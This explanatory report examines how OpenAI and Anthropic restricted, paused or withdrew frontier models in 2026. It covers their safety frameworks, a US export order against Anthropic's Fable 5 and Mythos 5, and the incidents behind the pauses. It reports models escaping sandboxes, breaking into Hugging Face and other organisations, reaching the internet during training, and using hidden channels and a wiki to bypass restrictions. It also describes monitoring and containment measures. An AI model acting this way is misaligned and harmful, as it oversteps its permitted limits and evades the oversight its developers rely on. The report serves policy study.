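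Under its conditional promise, OpenAI had to put a new set of safeguards in place before further developing or releasing a model with Critical cyber capability. The threshold led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the release came 27 days after the first warning. Whether the safeguards were good enough is harder to judge. The 2025 framework had left the safeguard standard for Critical capability for later, and OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary in the same post that confirmed Astra's level. Outsiders therefore could not compare them with a standard set in the framework before the result.

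OpenAI has since added more checks at earlier stages. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI considers a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, a long-term aim. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees, and external release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. At the time, the company was holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. These reviews give OpenAI more opportunities to stop a model before public release, but they don't add a rule for withdrawing one afterwards.

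### Limited releases

Developers also limited outsiders' access to frontier models other than Astra in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos Preview. One participant in the online discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* thought it important that Anthropic had based this decision on specific, easily understood concerns. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September.

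All three were staged releases, so they withheld access the public had never had rather than restoring an earlier restriction. Such limits are also less disruptive than a recall, because nobody has yet built a product that depends on the access.

Limits on a model's functions and limits on its users can fail in different ways. OpenAI gave the public most of Astra and relied on safeguards to block the dangerous functions, so a jailbreak could expose those functions to any customer. When a developer instead restricts who may use the model, a jailbreak is no use to someone without an account. The main danger then is an approved user misusing the model or losing control of an account. But a limit on users also denies everyone else the harmless functions, which OpenAI's approach keeps available.

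### When competitors have weaker safeguards

A developer may decide that its safeguards achieve little if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI's framework allows for this. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first confirm the situation rigorously and meet three conditions:

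- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 3. If the first three all had OpenAI's clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above 3. Each could argue that this adds little risk because attackers would use the fourth company's model anyway. If the fourth company had published its model's weights, it could not withdraw the copies, so the others' reason for relaxing their safeguards might never go away.

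Anthropic's clauses work the other way round. They do not relax a general duty to delay, because the current policy no longer has one. They create a duty to delay in particular situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
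| It has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. They also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to delay then, but its policy wouldn't require it.

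The difference between the two companies matters most when they know little about their competitors. OpenAI needs firm evidence before it can relax its safeguards, so they stay in place when it is uncertain, whereas Anthropic can continue when uncertain because its promise to delay applies only if it has firm evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

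### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect that day, removed that unconditional pledge.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. It also said that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It had come to see fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid.

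The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the company had kept the pledge, inconclusive tests might have forced it to pause.

One objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, because that is when it would otherwise be tempted to continue. A pledge that lapses when competitors don't cooperate may offer little protection then.

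GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, nevertheless gave the change qualified support. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI preferred honesty about the company's constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It argued that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and other developers followed its example, so a weaker promise from Anthropic could make it easier for them to weaken theirs.

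The physicist Max Tegmark, a longtime advocate of AI regulation, blames the companies for the competition they now cite as a justification. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic may still be right that a pause by one company could fail, but Tegmark's argument suggests judging the company partly by whether it supports rules that would bind everyone.

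Anthropic has since shown restraint without the pledge. By late November 2026, it had paused general releases, postponed its next training run, and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also said it would extend the training delay if its safety work was not ready by January. These decisions are evidence that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. They are also easier to reverse than a rule, because Anthropic could resume general releases without breaking a promise or changing its policy.

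Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this or why anyone should expect it to stop. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants a law that requires risk assessments. Mowshowitz supports this but does not see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance document for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own policy.

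## Restrictions developers imposed after incidents

Developers' safety frameworks contain few rules for withdrawing a model already in use, so the companies mostly decide case by case. In a developer-initiated recall, the maker withdraws or corrects a product in use without an order from a regulator. For an AI model, this could range from adding one filter to shutting the model down completely. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 doesn't count, because the US government ordered it. In most of the developer-initiated recalls in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took access away from their own researchers and training systems, and customers noticed little.

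### The range of options

O'Brien and colleagues drew up the basic scheme in 2023 for models that customers reach through a developer's servers. Arranged roughly from mildest to strongest, a developer's options are:

- Tighter filters block certain answers, such as code that looks like malware or the genetic sequence of a virus. Customers keep the rest of the model.
- Usage limits cap how many prompts a customer can send in an hour, or how many people or applications can use the model. They slow down misuse that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation, but do little about a single dangerous answer.
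- Removal of tools stops the model from browsing the web or operating other software. A related measure stops it from setting itself new tasks.
- Limits on users block known offenders, or block everyone except an approved list.
- A return to an earlier version gives customers an older model while the developer repairs the new one. This fails if the older model has the same fault, in which case the developer may have to withdraw both.
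- A full shutdown takes the model away from everybody. The developer can also cut the power to the machines that run it, delete it, or keep it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return.

The order is only approximate. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures that developers can combine, for example by letting outside auditors retrain a model while ordinary customers can only use it. The effect of a measure also depends on the customer. Someone who uses a model to edit text will hardly notice if it can no longer browse the web, but a company that sells a travel-booking agent may have to close. If a developer limits who can use a model, anyone left off the list loses access completely.

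Milder measures can also fail. In one of their hypothetical cases, somebody leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to invent attacks that get past the filters on a stronger model from another company. The stronger model begins giving out dangerous information, including a way to make airborne rabies, and its developer cannot fix the filters fast enough. The developer considers limiting access to trusted customers, but the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so the developer shuts the stronger model down for everyone. It restores service after training its detection systems against the leaked model and testing the result, possibly with outside experts to certify it.

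### Early withdrawals

Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers have built into their own services.

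On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its testers had found the new version slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because test results and a trial with users looked good.

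The rollback was easy because a working older version existed and OpenAI controlled the servers. It was also easy to check, because anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the problem and whether it had gone away afterwards. The 2026 incidents, however, happened inside test and training systems that no customer can see.

### A model that kept trying

In one of the 2026 cases, OpenAI suspended its staff's use of a long-horizon model, meaning one that can work on a task for a long time without help. The company did so because, by its account, the model often kept trying after it reached the limits of its sandbox (the isolated environment in which a developer runs a model) and looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models would stop at that point and return to the user.

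In one internal test, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around the sandbox's restrictions to do so.

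The damage in this example was slight, and the model had done useful research. It didn't need a hostile goal to break the rules. It chose the wrong one of two conflicting instructions and treated the sandbox as an obstacle. The case is a fairly early warning, because the same persistence could do much more harm in a model working on a cyberattack test.

### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Business Standard reports that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in a sandbox, but they escaped through a software flaw. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

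OpenAI then paused the frontier-model jobs in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, but required a stronger sandbox for jobs that ran code written by a model. It also redesigned its network controls so that breaking through one part of the system would not be enough to reach the internet. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving its new model Astra were still waiting to move to the new system. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so the restriction delayed that research less than other work.

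OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning runs and did not cover some training and tests that involved tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check for warning signs inside the model as it generates text and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine what the model did. The most serious alerts go to staff immediately. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

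OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in response to both the breach and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

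### Anthropic's summer pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. As in OpenAI's case, Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that one incident involved an outside company's misconfigured test environment.

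Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower restriction. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, but other training could continue.

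Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned researchers who normally work on pretraining to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This requirement was more definite than a promise to resume when ready, but it didn't determine when a paused training environment could restart, and Anthropic decided whether a team had met the criteria.

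### OpenAI's September halt

Two months after the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the model sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

Reports disagree about the date of the incident. EdexLive published a wire story that gives 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. Doan reported on 26 September that OpenAI had discovered the incident less than a week earlier, which also fits 20 September. The wire story probably left out the zero in "20".

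OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem quickly, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. OpenAI had described its 30-minute rule only a month before. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested automatic restrictions for failures that develop too fast for people to handle, but an automatic stop is only useful if the developer has tested it.

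After the incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, which is the only clearly permanent restriction among the 2026 cases.

OpenAI's condition for ending the wider halt was less clear. Doan reports that the halt would last until OpenAI fixed the sandbox flaw. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a broader condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Given access, an independent expert could check whether OpenAI had fixed a particular flaw much more easily than whether its confidence was justified. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and resume training.

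During the halt, OpenAI assigned teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from isolated machines, and hidden ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for services such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard reports that in almost every one of these services the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI evidently did more than patch the single mistake that had set off the halt. It fixed flaws in its own systems and contributed repairs to open-source software that other companies use.

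Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI said that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect, so safety depends partly on how fast staff react to an alert, which is what failed in September. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI also expects that more powerful future models may find unknown weaknesses.

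### Training without the internet

OpenAI announced on 23 October, after the September incident, that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. It must have begun cutting models off before 20 September, because OpenAI describes the model in its statement as finding a way out of its "offline world", the stored copy of the web. The halt gave OpenAI time to strengthen this existing restriction.

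Inside the offline world, agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. EdexLive reports that OpenAI now requires the limits to hold even when an agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. This standard is useful because it doesn't assume that the model will behave well, which the earlier long-horizon model's behaviour showed to be a risky assumption.

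Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that isolation was worth the trouble for one company acting alone. According to InfoCom, he argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them, wherever they were. OpenAI has avoided much of this disruption by isolating the models' work and leaving some services connected, but a model might exploit any connection that remains.

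Anthropic started limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction. Both restrictions are open-ended, but Anthropic's covers internal evaluations, while OpenAI's covers training and most testing.

### Delays that took nothing back

Two other decisions in autumn 2026 are boundary cases, because they mainly delayed access that people did not yet have.

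On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which no customer had ever used. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont reports. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The long-horizon model had shown a similar combination of persistence and unauthorised behaviour, which is difficult for a company that sells agents because customers pay for an agent that doesn't give up.

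Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is harder to classify, partly because news reports describe it differently. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company paused development of its next frontier model, while *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it was holding off releasing its next model. Anthropic took four separate steps: it delayed pretraining of its next model, postponed the full internal deployment of another, suspended general releases of new frontier models, and introduced the 14-day wait. Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment.

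The word "full" suggests that Anthropic postponed only a wider internal deployment. If so, no staff lost access they already had. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

Amodei said that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one caused the pretraining delay. He presents the company's measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The delay still gave Anthropic time for some of the same work that followed the summer's incidents. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious. Amodei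 thinks other companies would find problems on a similar scale if they searched with AI.

### The 2026 cases compared

The last two rows are the boundary cases.

| Case | Trigger | Layer | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends internal use of its long-horizon model | The model repeatedly tried to act outside its sandbox | Internal deployment | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI stops risky tool use in research clusters (July) | Hugging Face breach | Training and testing environment | Varied by job; many Astra jobs still paused on 18 August | Each job meets new security requirements |
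| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (summer) | Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability | Training environment | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses higher-risk training environments (summer) | Break-ins during tests | Training and testing environment | Several weeks for the training environments | Security criteria for reassigned staff; none announced for the models |
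| OpenAI halts frontier training with tools (September) | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and testing environment | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI trains frontier models offline (announced October) | Hugging Face breach and similar risks | Training environment | Open-ended | Safeguards that OpenAI thinks justify wider access |
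| Anthropic limits internet access in internal evaluations (October) | Unauthorised actions on real websites | Testing environment | Open-ended | Anthropic establishes that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorised behaviour in a more persistent model | Outside users | Open-ended | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and general releases (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | Training, internal deployment and outside users | At least six weeks for pretraining; 14 days before each new model helps build successors | Satisfactory progress on safety for pretraining; the 14-day wait ends automatically |

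### Fast decisions, slow discoveries

Both companies could restrict their models within days because they did not need anyone's permission. OpenAI cut off risky tool use as soon as it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, and it halted training within days of the September incident. Developers can usually act much faster than a regulator could, and they also know which computers and training runs to stop.

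Developers took longer to find out that something was wrong than to decide on a pause. OpenAI needed about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents as the likely cause, and the earliest break-in by Anthropic's models happened more than three months before the company disclosed the break-ins. In September, OpenAI's monitoring cut the detection time to minutes. Better monitoring may therefore limit damage more than a faster decision to pause, at least if someone can stop the model once the alert arrives.

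The companies also decide what counts as a trigger. When OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to get around restrictions, OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in a way its developer did not intend, but it treated the Hugging Face breach as a conventional security incident. The classification affected disclosure. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI says it investigated the Hugging Face breach immediately and disclosed it the next day, but it did not treat the wiki case with the same urgency. OpenAI says there is no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected behaviour by AI systems and admits that its own practice needs to expand.

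Commercial pressure makes the choice of exit condition more worrying. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that its September halt did real harm to its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. That harm gives OpenAI a reason to restart as soon as it can defend doing so, though it could also be evidence that OpenAI was serious, since a company that only wanted good publicity would have chosen something less damaging. Altman has also acknowledged the policy's limits, writing in September that by "pacing" OpenAI does not mean "stopping", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

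### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything the public knows about these restrictions comes from the companies that imposed them. Outsiders can't see whether a training run has stopped, and they would have trouble telling a pause from a quiet period between two runs. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a pause exists. Deutscher, citing the essay OpenAI published on 30 November, reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, delayed work on its next flagship model. The Free Press Journal's account of the same essay mentions only the September halt, and one news report is weak evidence for an additional delay.

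There are still some reasons to believe what the companies disclose. OpenAI published embarrassing details about the September incident, including the two hours it took to stop the run, which a company inventing a reassuring story would probably have left out. Victims can also provide independent evidence, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. But such evidence is available only when a model harms someone outside the company and the victim notices.

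In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants such evaluators to have access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could confirm that a pause had happened and that the promised safeguards were working before it ended. But Anthropic could still restart training over the evaluator's objections unless it also gave the evaluator a veto. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest form of shutdown would prevent this by keeping the model offline until an independent reviewer approved its return. Neither company announced such a condition for its summer or autumn restrictions.

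## The June 2026 US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when most of their 2026 pauses would begin and end. In June, however, the US Commerce Department took that decision away from Anthropic for its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by using export controls, the laws that limit what American companies may send abroad. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

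### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that Anthropic staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the US government had also approved the release.

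Amazon researchers then got past some of the safeguards. Amazon told senior officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to the newsletter keepingpacenews (*Lessons Being Learned with Fable*). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, conveyed the message, according to Reddie (2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

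Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But staying open and screening out foreigners would have been risky, because Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic might have broken the rule with each foreigner it missed.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted them by exempting a list of trusted partners, those partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Since the exemption covered whole organisations, nobody had to check each user's nationality. That suited Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted, but it would not have worked for a model open to the public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced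 AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption did not cover Fable 5.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
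| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the most detailed version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

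According to Reuters, Lutnick gave a different reason, writing that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be right if Lutnick named a danger without offering evidence for it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, also mentions a claim that officials feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. That claim comes from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

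Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On the night of the order, it said the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that the model had written code showing how to exploit one vulnerability.

By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence could already get from a Chinese model anything the order denied it.

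They don't completely settle the matter, though, because a technique that finds simple flaws in one program might find serious ones in another. Testers could only rule this out by trying the technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe tests of that kind. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in getting its models back. The best independent support comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, which tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. However, the public knows of this opinion only through Anthropic.

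Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* argues that Anthropic cannot both call its model uniquely dangerous and say that a jailbreak of it adds nothing to what other models offer. But both claims could be true, since a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model may unlock only its ordinary abilities. Still, Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos gave officials reason to worry about any bypass until they knew how much it unlocked.

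It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. According to Reuters' source, the administration first contacted the company on 12 June, so any request and refusal must have come on the same day as the order. In its statement that night, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and didn't mention a request. Officials may have asked for a fix, heard from Anthropic that the finding was too minor to need one, and taken that as a refusal.

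### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic worked closely with the government on Fable 5's new classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique almost every time, though that success rate applies only to this technique. Anthropic says that anything the model still reveals isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The classifier affects programmers most, because it also blocks more of their harmless requests. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work within that margin. If so, customers lost some harmless help because someone had found a way to get other harmless help. If the government was right about the danger, the classifier also gives real protection in return for that loss.

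Anthropic also promised the government four things:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
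- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Lutnick referred to such promises when he lifted the controls. In his letter of 30 June, quoted by Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, he wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and that it would work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. The order covered two existing models, but the government mostly gained influence over future ones. Anthropic's four promises don't give officials a veto, but a company that has just lost its best products overnight will probably listen carefully if government testers object to a release.

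### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can add an item to a public list of controlled items or send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation.

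Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). These letters often come before broader public rules. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

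Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 act and lets the Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, limits the power in two ways that could matter here:

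- The controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and a period for public comment. The models had been out for three days, so a process of this kind can hardly have covered them by name, though it might have covered some wider class of technology.
- The Secretary may not use the power on anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials". A model's answers might count as such materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as missing from the export regulations, but the act does apply it to controls under section 4817.

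The other provision was section 744.22 of the export regulations. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, BIS may require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will support the military intelligence services of certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and two further groups of countries that include Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial, so on paper even an application to give a British hospital access to Fable 5 would probably have failed.

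The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American company that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in California has exported them to Canada.

### The argument for the order, step by step

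Commerce has not published its legal reasoning, but an order this broad seems to depend on four claims:

1. The models are technology that Commerce can control.
2. A foreign national who uses a model receives that technology, which the regulations call a release.
3. That release is an export.
4. The risk justifies requiring a licence for every foreign national.

**The models as controlled technology.** Rozenshtein thinks that model weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a whole model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't say which item he meant. A Biden administration rule had put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May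 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to repair a faulty safeguard. It wouldn't affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests Anthropic could also have used an exception for software that is already widely available. That exception would work better for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which only a few partners had. It also fits badly with Anthropic's best defence, which is that users never receive the software.

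The claim that using Fable 5 counts as a release of technology looks weakest. Users send the model text and get text back, without seeing its weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that the controls don't already cover it.

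Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, which copies some of that model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this.

The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers wrote. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make access to object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

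The comparison helps Anthropic less with users abroad, because sending object code to another country is still an export. Even for those users, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sends something controlled, and the weights stay in the United States. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it would better justify limiting heavy or suspicious use than blocking ordinary use by, for example, a Canadian programmer.

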